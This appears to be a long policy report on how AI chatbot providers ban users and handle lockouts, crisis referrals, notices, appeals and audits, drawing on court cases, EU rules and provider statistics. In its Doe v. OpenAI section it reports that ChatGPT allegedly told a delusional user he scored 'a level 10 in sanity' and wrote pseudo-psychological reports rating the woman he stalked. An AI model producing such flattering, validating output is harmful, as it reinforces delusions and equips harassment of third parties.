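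A model could persist without paying close attention to the user. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about it after the user changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. The newer version gave up sooner in all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions. They tested the models without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may add, such as Anthropic's banner, so results in those apps may differ.

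Chatbots may also miss less direct disclosures. Sentio found that one model's first reply acknowledged the risk about 85% of the time when a user mentioned past self-injury, but only about 27% of the time when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. A provider that uses similar software to screen accounts before a ban should expect it to miss some users at risk.

### The minimum that survives the objections

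A chatbot would not qualify as an emergency department under any of CMS's three tests, because no state licenses it as one, companies do not generally offer it as emergency care, and far fewer than a third of its conversations concern emergencies. It also cannot examine anyone. These are good reasons not to demand treatment from a provider, but the case for showing a crisis number rests on the more modest principle that someone who can help a person in mortal danger with almost no sacrifice should do so.

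Anyone with a phone can already call a crisis line (988 in the United States), so it is reasonable for a provider to send people there instead of building its own service. But Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people in crisis call when a search engine shows them the number. One user Tang interviewed feared that a call would bring the police to the door, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization. A locked screen should therefore also offer text and chat lines and suggest contacting a friend.

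The most serious objection is that the chatbot may be making the crisis worse. Sophie Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death. Her mother believes that without it Sophie would have opened up to her friends, therapist or parents, and "might be alive today," according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody can know whether that is true. But in a study described in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), 3% of participants volunteered that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Self-reports like these can't settle which effect is more common. If a chatbot is encouraging a particular user to die, though, the provider should stop that conversation at once and show the crisis contacts instead.

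None of the three objections rules out the locked screen. It directs people to existing services rather than providing therapy, and it keeps them away from a chatbot that may be harming them. Fraudsters gain nothing from it, so there is no reason to make anyone prove that their crisis is real. The provider's software will miss some people in danger, so the provider should show the screen to every user it locks out, in their language and in a form that works with screen readers.

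A crisis check before a ban is also justified, as long as it does not delay blocking something dangerous. Keeping a conversation open has weaker support. It makes sense for a short time, while a user is disclosing a danger and the model is responding safely, and the conversation should direct the user to a person who can help. A live handoff to a counselor would be better, but a provider can promise one only where a helpline has agreed to answer.

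## Notice and reasons

A crisis number on a lockout screen helps someone in danger, but users also need to know why they lost access and what they can do about it. Notice lets a user correct a mistake, for example by telling the provider that a thief was using the account. It gives someone who did break a rule a chance to stop. It also gives users time to move their work elsewhere and shows them what to address in an appeal.

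When a user should get notice depends on what they need to do. Someone who could still change their behavior needs a warning before the cutoff takes effect, and so does a business that has to switch to another model. Someone who only wants to contest the decision can do so afterward, as long as they know what it was based on.

### A bare notice and a better one

Suppose a company hires a trainer to teach its staff to recognize fraud. She asks a chatbot for eleven emails that pretend to come from a bank, so that her students can practice on them. The provider suspends her account and sends this:

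> We have suspended your account because you violated our policies.

She has sent 2,000 messages since she joined and can only guess which ones the provider means. If she guesses wrong, her appeal will defend something nobody objected to. A better notice might read:

> We suspended your account at 14:10 on June 9. You can read and download your old conversations but cannot start new ones. We will decide by June 16 whether to restore access. On June 3 and June 5 you asked for eleven emails that pretend to come from a bank and ask for passwords. Our fraud rule forbids messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Software flagged your requests, and a member of our staff then read them. If we have made a mistake, you can reply through the link below and attach anything that supports your explanation. Someone who did not make this decision will read your reply. If you are in crisis, you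 can reach the helplines below at any time.

This notice states the measure and how long it lasts, what the trainer did and when, and which rule it broke and why. It also states whether software or a person was involved, how to contest the decision, and what she can still use. She can send her contract the same afternoon. A real fraudster would learn that the provider had noticed his fake bank emails, but not which words had triggered the software.

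The provider should keep the email short and put the details behind the login, because a relative or an employer may read the user's email. The stated reason must be the real one. A user restricted for unsafe reliance may have broken no rule, in which case a template accusing them of a violation would be false and hurtful.

Milder measures, such as a switch to a weaker model, need notice too, because users can't contest a decision they don't know about.

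### Memphis Light v. Craft

The US Supreme Court case *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978) shows how little a warning helps people who don't know how to dispute it. In 1972, Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electric meters. For about a year they received two bills a month, and Memphis's city utility cut them off five times for nonpayment. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, but nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her who could correct the bills.

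In its final notices, the utility told customers to pay by a certain date or lose service. It had staff who reviewed disputed bills, and it handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973. But its secretary-treasurer conceded that it had never given customers a description of the procedure.

The Court ruled six to three for the Crafts. Before cutting off service, the utility had to tell customers how to protest the cut-off and let them put their case to an employee with the power to fix the error. The majority wanted notices to explain "where, during which hours of the day, and before whom" a customer could dispute a bill. It required only "adequate time" to present the complaint and set no number of days. The dissenters thought a homeowner didn't need to be told how to complain about a bill, though Mary Craft's repeated trips to the office suggest otherwise.

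The Court used the balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge. Losing water or heat even briefly can endanger health, and billing by computer made errors a real risk. The Court cited an earlier case in which New York's utility regulator had adjusted the bill in the customer's favor in 16% of the complaints it investigated. A meeting with an employee would cost the utility little. The government may act without a prior hearing only when the loss is unlikely to be serious and its procedures are reliable enough to keep the risk of error low.

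The utility argued that customers could sue instead. The Court rejected this partly because the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. That reasoning applies at least as well to a free chatbot user who can recover at most $100.

The ruling protects customers of government utilities who are legally entitled to service. The Crafts were entitled to it because Tennessee law let a utility cut people off only for good cause. So even if the Constitution bound AI companies, a user whose contract let the company end service without a reason might have no such entitlement. If a provider commits to cutting users off only on published grounds, they can contest whether those grounds apply.

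### Three European rules

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) protects business users of online intermediaries. Digital Watch's *EU Regulation on platform-to-business relations enters into force* describes these users as people and companies that offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary, such as an online marketplace. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) cover bank accounts and other payment services under open-ended contracts made on or after April 28, 2026.

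| Rule | When the user must get notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | By the time the restriction starts | The provider has no electronic contact details; deceptive, high-volume commercial content; certain official orders |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 4 | By the start of a restriction or suspension; 30 days before ending the whole service | A legal duty to act sooner; an imperative reason under national law; repeated breaches of the terms |
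| UK payment accounts | 90 days before closure | No notice in cases such as suspected serious crime; notice without the 90-day wait for some abuse of staff or false information |

Article 17 requires nearly everything in the trainer's notice. The company must state the restriction, its duration where relevant, the facts behind it, any use of automated means, the rule or law it relied on and why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. But the statement can arrive at the moment the account closes, which leaves the user no time to prepare. The article also applies only when the company acts because information the user provided was illegal or broke its terms. A ban for living in an unsupported country or for not paying therefore seems to fall outside it.

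Under the 2019 regulation, an intermediary that cuts off a business without 30 days' notice must generally still give it reasons without undue delay. It can withhold them if the law forbids disclosure, or if it can demonstrate that the business repeatedly broke the terms. The second exception is hard to defend. A real repeat offender may know what it did, but a business that software has wrongly flagged three times also looks like a repeat offender, and it can't show the mistake without reasons.

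This regulation probably does little for most companies that build on an AI model. A tutoring app that sells subscriptions on its own website uses the provider as a supplier, not as a marketplace. A business that reached its customers through an app directory inside a chatbot would have a better claim. The regulation may also be repealed. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the plan, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the repeal in May. Parliament and Council were still negotiating in October, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

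The British rule is the most generous. A bank must explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and must say how to complain to the bank and to the financial ombudsman, where the customer has that right. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says the rule changed because customers were unlikely to understand why their bank was dropping them, and because the previous minimum notice of two months was too short to find another bank. Older contracts keep the two-month period, and larger businesses can agree to give up the new protection.

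A British bank may close an account with no notice at all in five situations:

- It can't complete the customer checks that money laundering law requires.
- Immigration law requires the closure.
- A regulator or minister orders it.
- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the service in connection with a serious crime.
- The bank reasonably believes that the customer probably committed an offense while supplying goods or services to someone else, and used the account in connection with it.

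The Treasury first proposed a stricter test for serious crime, reasonable belief, but relaxed it after the financial industry objected that it would be too hard to meet.

The bank can also skip the 90 days in two other situations, but it must normally send the notice and reasons without delay. One is conduct toward its staff that the bank considers a harassment or public order offense. The other is false information that led the bank to open an account it would otherwise have refused.

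Most AI users need less than ninety days' notice, since they can usually replace a chatbot faster than a bank account. But AI providers could usefully copy the distinction between waiving the notice period and withholding the reasons. For example, a provider can immediately ban a man for threatening its support staff and still tell him why.

### How far the Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

A company can owe a statement of reasons for one feature of a chatbot and not for another. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), if the Act covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those. Anthropic takes this approach in its February 2026 report, which covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai and doesn't list them. A user who loses an account can't tell from the report whether Article 17, which requires a statement of reasons, applies.

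On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. The designation addresses only part of ChatGPT, however. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because its chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. They point out that its 159.1 million search users are only part of its European user base, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

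The designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 applies, because that article covers hosting services and it is unclear under the Act whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosts, and that ChatGPT is also a host because it stores users' prompts and the custom GPTs they build. They contend that users who type a query implicitly ask the company to store it, because the service needs stored input to work as users expect. They acknowledge that scholars disagree on how to classify search engines.

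Their argument is convincing for custom GPTs, uploaded files and saved conversations, which users deliberately leave with the company and come back to. It is weaker for a question from a user who wants only an answer. So someone OpenAI bans for publishing a GPT that writes racist abuse has a strong claim to a statement of reasons, but the claim is doubtful if the ban is over a single private question. A rule limited to search would be even odder in practice, because it could cover one message in a conversation and not the next. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries.

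The Act therefore covers parts of these products, but whether it applies to bans over private chats is unsettled. A provider could avoid this question by sending every banned user the same kind of statement. It must be able to write one for the features the Act covers, and a banned user normally loses all the features at once.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell users

OpenAI warns users about certain violations before it deactivates an account and gives them a set time to respond, which serves one of the main purposes of notice. Its help page doesn't specify which violations get a warning, and it groups the possible reasons for a ban into broad categories, such as "Deceptive behavior and scams" and "Other inappropriate or illegal content". If a notice gave the fraud trainer only the first of these labels, she could probably work out what had happened, but she would learn almost nothing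 from the second.

Google promises to notify users of confirmed violations, while OpenAI says only that it "may notify" them, and Anthropic's general consumer terms let the company act without notice.

A vague notice can also lead innocent people to suspect themselves. The anonymous employee of the agricultural technology company described doing this, but one user's report can't show how common the problem is.

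### When notice may come late

A provider shouldn't give advance notice to someone who is using the system to prepare an attack, because he could use the remaining time to get the rest of the instructions he needs. Once it has cut him off, explaining why rarely adds to the danger. The main exception is an explanation that exposes someone else. If his sister reported him, a notice that quotes her message could put her at risk. The provider can cite his own messages without mentioning her. Article 17 allows this because it requires a company to identify whoever reported the content only where "strictly necessary".

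A police inquiry can justify a longer delay, because a suspect who learns of it may destroy evidence or flee. Courts in some countries can also forbid a company to tell a user that the police have asked for data. But losing the account may alert a suspect whatever reason the provider gives, so the provider and the police need to decide first whether to ban him now. If they go ahead, the provider can cite the rule against planning violence without mentioning the police. It shouldn't invent a technical fault, because an innocent user would waste days trying to fix it.

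Any delay in giving reasons should have an end date. Under the British bank rules, a customer suspected of serious crime may never learn why the account was closed. Banks often have to keep quiet because of laws against tipping off suspected money launderers, but most AI bans involve no such law. Permanent silence would also mostly affect innocent people. In the earlier invented example, nearly three-quarters of the users whom reviewers judged dangerous were not planning violence. A provider could record why it is withholding its reasons, then give them to the user after, say, 60 days unless a senior employee renews the delay.

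### Keeping detection methods secret

A provider can usually tell users which rule they broke, and how, without revealing much about how it found out. The rules are already public, and guilty users know what they did. Providers do have good reason to keep their detection methods secret, because a spammer who knew that the software flagged accounts after 200 messages an hour would send fewer.

Withholding the reasons for bans also hides a provider's rules less than it seems to. Suppose the software bans accounts that exceed a fixed number of messages an hour, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. A spammer can try 500, then 750 if the account stays open or 250 if it is banned, and keep halving the range. He will find the limit in about ten tests, even if the provider never explains a ban.

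Reasons help him more if a single message triggered the ban. If he sent 100 messages and the notice quotes the one that the software caught, he is spared up to seven tests to find it. Those tests are little trouble for someone with a supply of stolen cards. The fraud trainer has only one account and can't run any tests, so withholding reasons hurts her far more than it hurts him.

The provider can reduce this small advantage by describing several days of conduct instead of quoting the message that triggered the flag. It can also delay some low-risk bans and issue them in batches, as video game companies do with cheaters, so that users can't easily tell which action led to the ban.

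The Tumbler Ridge case gives some support to those who favor secrecy. If the plaintiffs are right about what Jesse Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT, she knew the reason for her ban while she was evading it. But someone who had written about shootings could have guessed the reason even from an email that gave almost no detail.

Companies already disclose their methods in general terms. Anthropic says publicly that it runs several classifiers at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm, and that it compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Article 17 requires little more about methods. A company must tell the user whether it used automated means, but it doesn't have to publish a threshold or the words its software is set to detect.

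Secrecy is easier to justify when describing the conduct would reveal how the provider detected it, as is often the case with linked accounts. If a provider tells a fraudster that it caught him because 40 accounts shared a payment card, he will use a different card for each one next time. The provider could instead tell the user only that it believes the account belongs to someone it has already banned, and ask for proof of identity or payment. A banned user's innocent roommate could answer that notice but couldn't challenge the evidence, so someone who can see the whole file would have to check it on appeal.

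The spam exception in Article 17 goes further and lets a company send no statement at all. That suits a network of fake accounts, but a marketing agency wrongly flagged by software as one would get no statement either. Even at 63,000 bans a day, software could use the ban record to fill in a short notice with the rule, the dates, the kind of conduct and a link to appeal. If the record lacks the rule or the conduct, the provider should identify them before it bans anyone.

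## Appeals and the correction of mistakes

A good notice tells the fraud trainer what to dispute, but someone with the power to lift her suspension still has to consider her reply. She would like to be heard before she loses access, while the provider may want to cut her off first. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court faced the same choice in two cases about people losing public benefits, and it gave opposite answers. Neither ruling binds a private company, but the Court's reasons can help a provider decide which users to hear before cutting them off.

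### Two cases about public benefits

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), New York City residents on welfare challenged how the city stopped their payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should stop, seven days beforehand the city sent a letter giving its reasons, and the recipient could reply in writing. But recipients could argue their case in person only at a hearing after the payments had stopped. Those who won received the payments they had missed.

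The Court ruled five to three that this hearing came too late, because a family that loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while it waits for back pay. The city therefore had to let recipients appear in person, present evidence and question the witnesses against them before it stopped the payments. They could bring a lawyer, though the city didn't have to supply one. The official who decided had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the decision under review. Written answers were not enough, partly because many recipients could not write well and partly because they could not know in advance what would concern the official.

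Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that a government unable to remove people quickly would become slower to admit them. Similarly, if bans became very expensive, an AI provider might demand a passport from everyone who signs up.

Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court refused to extend the Goldberg hearing to disability benefits. A state agency had reviewed medical reports on George Eldridge, told him why it thought his disability had ended, and let him reply in writing before his payments stopped. He could get an oral hearing only afterward. The Court, by six votes to two, found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

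1. The interest at stake: what the person would lose, and for how long.
2. The risk of error: how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra step would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra step.

Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor, so the Court expected most recipients to have something else to live on. It also thought doctors' reports were more reliable than the disputed accounts of behavior in many welfare cases. But a rule based on the average claimant can badly misjudge individual cases. A final decision after a hearing typically took more than a year. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

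The factors can be weighed with a rough calculation. Suppose a hearing before a cut-off lowers the chance of a wrongful ban from 5% to 2%. If a wrongful ban costs a small firm $20,000, the hearing is worth $600 to the firm on average, so a provider that would spend $50 of staff time on it should hold it. If a wrongful ban costs a casual user $20, the same hearing is worth 60 cents. The provider must also count any harm a guilty user could do during the delay.

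The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that this way of thinking values a hearing only for making the decision more accurate. People may also want to be heard because it is degrading to be judged by someone who won't listen. That is a good reason to let every banned user reply, even if replies rarely change the outcome, but it doesn't show that the reply has to come before the ban.

### Who should be heard before the cut-off

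A man who opened a free account last week to ask for recipes can usually wait until after a ban for a hearing, because he has little to lose and can open an account elsewhere in minutes. Holding a hearing before every ban of this kind would also give spammers extra time on millions of accounts. The man should still have a free appeal form that he can reach without logging in.

A provider should normally hear from a business before cutting it off. The business stands to lose a lot, the provider has its contact details, and far fewer businesses than free users face a ban. The firm may also have information that the software lacks, for instance that the suspicious requests came from an employee who left on Friday. A phone call to the administrator might have prevented Anthropic's mistaken suspension of Belo, the Argentine company. Written questions and a day or two to answer them would be enough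 for most firms, since the evidence is mainly in logs and contracts.

A dependent user, someone who would be seriously harmed by losing access and can't quickly replace it, has the best claim to a Goldberg hearing, which is held before the cutoff. If the blind user wrongly loses access on an evening when she needs to read her medicine labels, a later apology won't help her read them in time. The hearing should also let her explain herself by voice or in a live chat, because some of the people with the most to lose will struggle to write a formal appeal.

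If a user may be about to hurt someone, the provider should act first, whatever the type of account, and hear the user's side soon afterward. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for the trainer because he might serve the whole suspension before getting a decision. An AI provider has the same problem if it suspends someone for a week and answers the appeal on the tenth day. OpenAI and Anthropic should set deadlines for appeals, such as one day for dependent users and businesses and two weeks for free accounts.

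### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year, how many appeals it receives, and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.1% |
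| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.4% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose 25-fold. The software may have become less accurate as Anthropic banned more people. The company may also have started reading appeals more carefully, or banning more people for things they can easily disprove, such as living in an unsupported country. The totals aren't broken down by the reason for the ban, so they don't show which explanation is right.

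The periods also may not be fully comparable. Anthropic described its bans in late 2024 and the first half of 2025 as enforcement of its usage policy. Since the second half of 2025, it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That change came before the overturn rate jumped, so it does not explain the jump on its own.

The share of bans that were mistakes depends on how many of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong. If none were, and the company decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 bans were wrongful, or 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were instead wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million were wrongful, or 10.6%.

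The true number of wrongful bans depends on the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, *a*, and the share of those appeals that reviewers grant, *r*. If all 42,000 reversals were right, the number is 42,000 / (*a* × *r*). If every wrongly banned person appeals and reviewers catch every mistake, this gives 42,000. If one in three appeals and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, it gives about 158,000. The figure of 1.2 million follows if wrongly banned people appeal at the same 3.5% rate as everyone else and reviewers make no errors.

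Innocent people probably appeal more often than guilty ones, because a spammer can abandon an account while a subscriber with two years of saved work has a reason to try to get it back. That would put the number of innocent people cut off well below 1.2 million. But many innocent people may miss the notice, move to another company or assume that an appeal is pointless, and some who appeal will lose. Even 42,000 is not a firm minimum, since some reversals may have been mistakes.

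The parties in Mathews also disagreed about the reversal rate for disability decisions, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which cases they counted. The Court remarked that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of how fair a procedure is.

Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's bans. The company publishes figures on government requests and child safety reports but no comparable table of bans and appeals, according to *Public Data*, a page from the anonymous campaign No AI Lockout.

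### How an audit would find the error rate

A provider could estimate its error rate by taking a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed, and having experienced reviewers decide each case again. The reviewers should see the user's record but not the software's label or the original decision, since either could bias them.

Even a random sample of 400 bans would help. The reviewers would expect to find one or two mistakes if the error rate were 0.4%, and about 42 if it were 10.6%. A sample of 2,000 would be more precise. If 60 of those bans were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about three-quarters of a percentage point. For 11.4 million bans, that is between about 260,000 and 430,000 mistakes. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so a provider with a hundred times as many bans would not need a larger sample.

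Auditors can't tell from some records, such as a security tester's request for malware, whether a ban was right, so they would sometimes have to write to the user and ask. Many users won't reply, and the provider should report those cases separately instead of counting them as correct bans. A random sample of all bans might consist mostly of spam and miss a serious problem in a small but important group, so the provider should also draw extra cases from such groups, including businesses, people who write in less common languages, and users it banned over violence.

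The provider's own auditors may repeat its mistakes. For example, if the provider wrongly treats all requests for exploit code as criminal, they may do so too. An outside auditor should therefore choose the sample and check at least part of their work. The same auditor could also examine a random sample of reinstated accounts to find people the provider should not have let back in.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

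Sometimes a provider finds on its own that it has suspended many people by mistake. OpenAI reported on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended." It restored their access and dealt with the effects on their subscriptions and credits. The statement did not include the cause or the number of users affected.

Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the status record, dates the incident to June 5 and says the affected users received an email once they had their accounts back. It lists the incident as lasting two hours and 42 minutes, while Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), another copy, lists almost 17 hours, ending the next morning. The two services may have counted the incident as over at different points, with subscriptions taking longer to repair than logins.

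OpenAI was right to restore these people without making each one prove their innocence. As Danielle Citron argued about government computer systems, individual appeals are not enough when the rule itself is faulty. When one appeal reveals such a fault, the provider should look for everyone else removed under the rule and restore them, even if they never appealed.

A bulk correction can still miss someone. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Kanon0917 describes losing an account on June 5 at 17:53 UTC, almost two hours after the incident ended according to Pulsetic's record. The computer vision student had stored paper outlines and experiment notes in the account, and reported that appeals went unanswered for days while other users got their accounts back. An OpenAI staff member asked for the case number and moved the discussion to a private support ticket.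 The same fault may have caused the suspension, or the cause may have been unrelated, but the student should not have had to post publicly to get someone to look at the case. After an error like this, a provider could recheck every ban made within a day of it.

### Doe v. OpenAI

A wrongful reinstatement is the opposite mistake, in which the provider restores someone it should have kept out. A woman suing as Jane Doe accuses OpenAI of wrongly reinstating her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, made the allegations in their *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco on April 9. Doe had not seen the man's chat logs and relied on documents he sent her and on his emails to OpenAI, on which he had secretly copied her.

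According to the complaint, the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe after months of using ChatGPT that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional in July 2025, he answered that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave her a "Final Integrity Score" of 26% and him 96%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

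On about August 28, 2025, OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The complaint attributes the decision to an automated safety system. He appealed at once, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day, saying it had reviewed his account carefully and would consider no more requests. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologized and restored the account. The complaint says a member of the safety team made the decision to restore it.

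OpenAI first upheld the ban and then called it incorrect, so at least one of the two reviews was wrong. Doe's lawyers argue that the second was wrong because the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But they learned of those titles from a screenshot the man sent Doe around September 25, nearly four weeks after the reinstatement, so it doesn't prove that a reviewer could have seen the conversations in August. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar who read the exhibits, guesses that it refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnea suffocate their babies in the womb. A file list quoted in the complaint includes a paper on that theory.

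The weapons label may therefore have been a false alarm that OpenAI was right to withdraw. That alone would not justify restoring the account without any restriction. If the reviewer read conversations about a real woman whom the user was harassing, the reviewer had found a different violation. OpenAI could then have told the user that it was dropping the weapons charge, explained the new one, and kept the relevant functions blocked while he answered. An appeal reviewer who checks only the original label may let a dangerous user back on a technicality. If the reviewer finds another reason for the ban, the user cannot reply to it unless he is told what it is.

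Soon afterward, while trying to recover his paid subscription, the man allegedly sent OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports naming Doe, which he called scientific research. OpenAI replied with instructions for logging in and asked for a screen recording if the problem continued. He wrote back that the matter was "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. Staff who handle appeals and account problems need a way to pass such messages to people trained to assess them.

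Doe reported him to OpenAI on November 13, 2025. She named him, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. The next day, OpenAI support replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The man left her voicemails threatening her with injury, and on December 31 he allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message about her, which he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

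A criminal court found the user unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8, it released him because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail. The charges were dismissed, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Doe asked the civil court to keep him off OpenAI's products and to make the company tell her if he tried to return, warn other potential victims and the police, and give her his chat logs.

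OpenAI had already suspended the account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying it did so on April 8, when it was "first informed of the situation". That is hard to reconcile with Doe's report in November, unless the company meant the user's release. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17 and to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction.

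### Hearing the user and the victim

The man was not a party to Doe's suit, so nobody represented him at the April hearing. Volokh objects in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that a court had restricted the man's access to a means of communication without hearing him. OpenAI raised a similar concern, citing Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. OpenAI could have banned the man on its own without any First Amendment problem, but a judge's order is an act of government, which the First Amendment restricts.

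Volokh says an emergency order might be justified, especially where a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell. Here a court had found the man unfit for trial but had not convicted him. The order was also short, and Doe faced a serious threat. These facts make a temporary suspension defensible, but the court should try to hear him before issuing a longer order. Since he might be unable to speak for himself, the court could appoint someone to speak for him.

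OpenAI let the user appeal and complain about his subscription, but Doe, the victim, says she could only send an email and wait. When someone reports a threat to themselves, the provider should give them a case number and tell them whether it has acted. If it later considers reinstating the user, it should invite the victim to send new information. If it believes the user may still be dangerous, it is usually better not to restore the account, but if it does, it should warn the victim first.

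Complaints from people who say they are victims can be false. A stalker could accuse the woman he is stalking to try to get her work account banned. The provider therefore shouldn't ban someone on a complaint alone, but it can use the complaint to decide which conversations to read. Doe's allegations would have been easy to check, because ChatGPT had written the reports about her and they included her full name. The provider can tell her that it has restricted the user without showing her his private conversations.

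### Human and independent review in Europe

European law already gives some people a right to a formal complaints process, not just an email address. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept complaints about restrictions and bans, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and platforms may not rely on automation alone. People who reported illegal content can use the same process if the platform decides not to act, which is close to the standing that Doe lacked. Small companies are mostly exempt, and these rules, like Article 23, probably don't cover private chats.

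Under Article 21, a user who loses the complaint can go to a certified dispute body independent of the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and if they win, the platform pays the body's charges.

The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, sided with users in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of those were default decisions, which users won because the platform had not supplied the disputed material. These rates are a poor guide to moderation decisions as a whole, as the 10.6%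 is to all of Anthropic's bans, because few users go this far and those who do may have unusually strong cases. They do show that platforms' own complaint systems leave in place many decisions that an outsider would change or that the platform doesn't defend.

People who find work through an app have stronger rights. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024), which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, protects drivers and couriers, among others. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent similar mistakes, if necessary by changing or abandoning the software.

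The directive doesn't protect a translator who works with a chatbot, because she finds her clients elsewhere. But her loss can be just as serious if she needs the chatbot to work fast enough to earn a living. The EU's general data protection law may help her more. It restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and when it permits such decisions, it usually gives the person a right to have a human intervene. A court would have to decide whether losing access to a chatbot is significant enough.

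A decision can be effectively automated even when a person signs off on it. In 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber had used a largely automated process to deactivate several drivers for alleged fraud, and that its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. An AI provider that gives reviewers 30 seconds for each appeal would have the same weakness. It can test for this by secretly including appeals whose correct outcome it already knows and counting how many its reviewers get right.

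### What review would cost

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 allow a rough estimate of what each safeguard would cost a large provider. The times and shares in the table are assumptions. The €95 fee is the one Appeals Centre Europe set for platforms when it launched.

| Safeguard | Cases in six months | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every ban, as for platform workers | 11.4 million | 10 minutes | About 1,800 staff |
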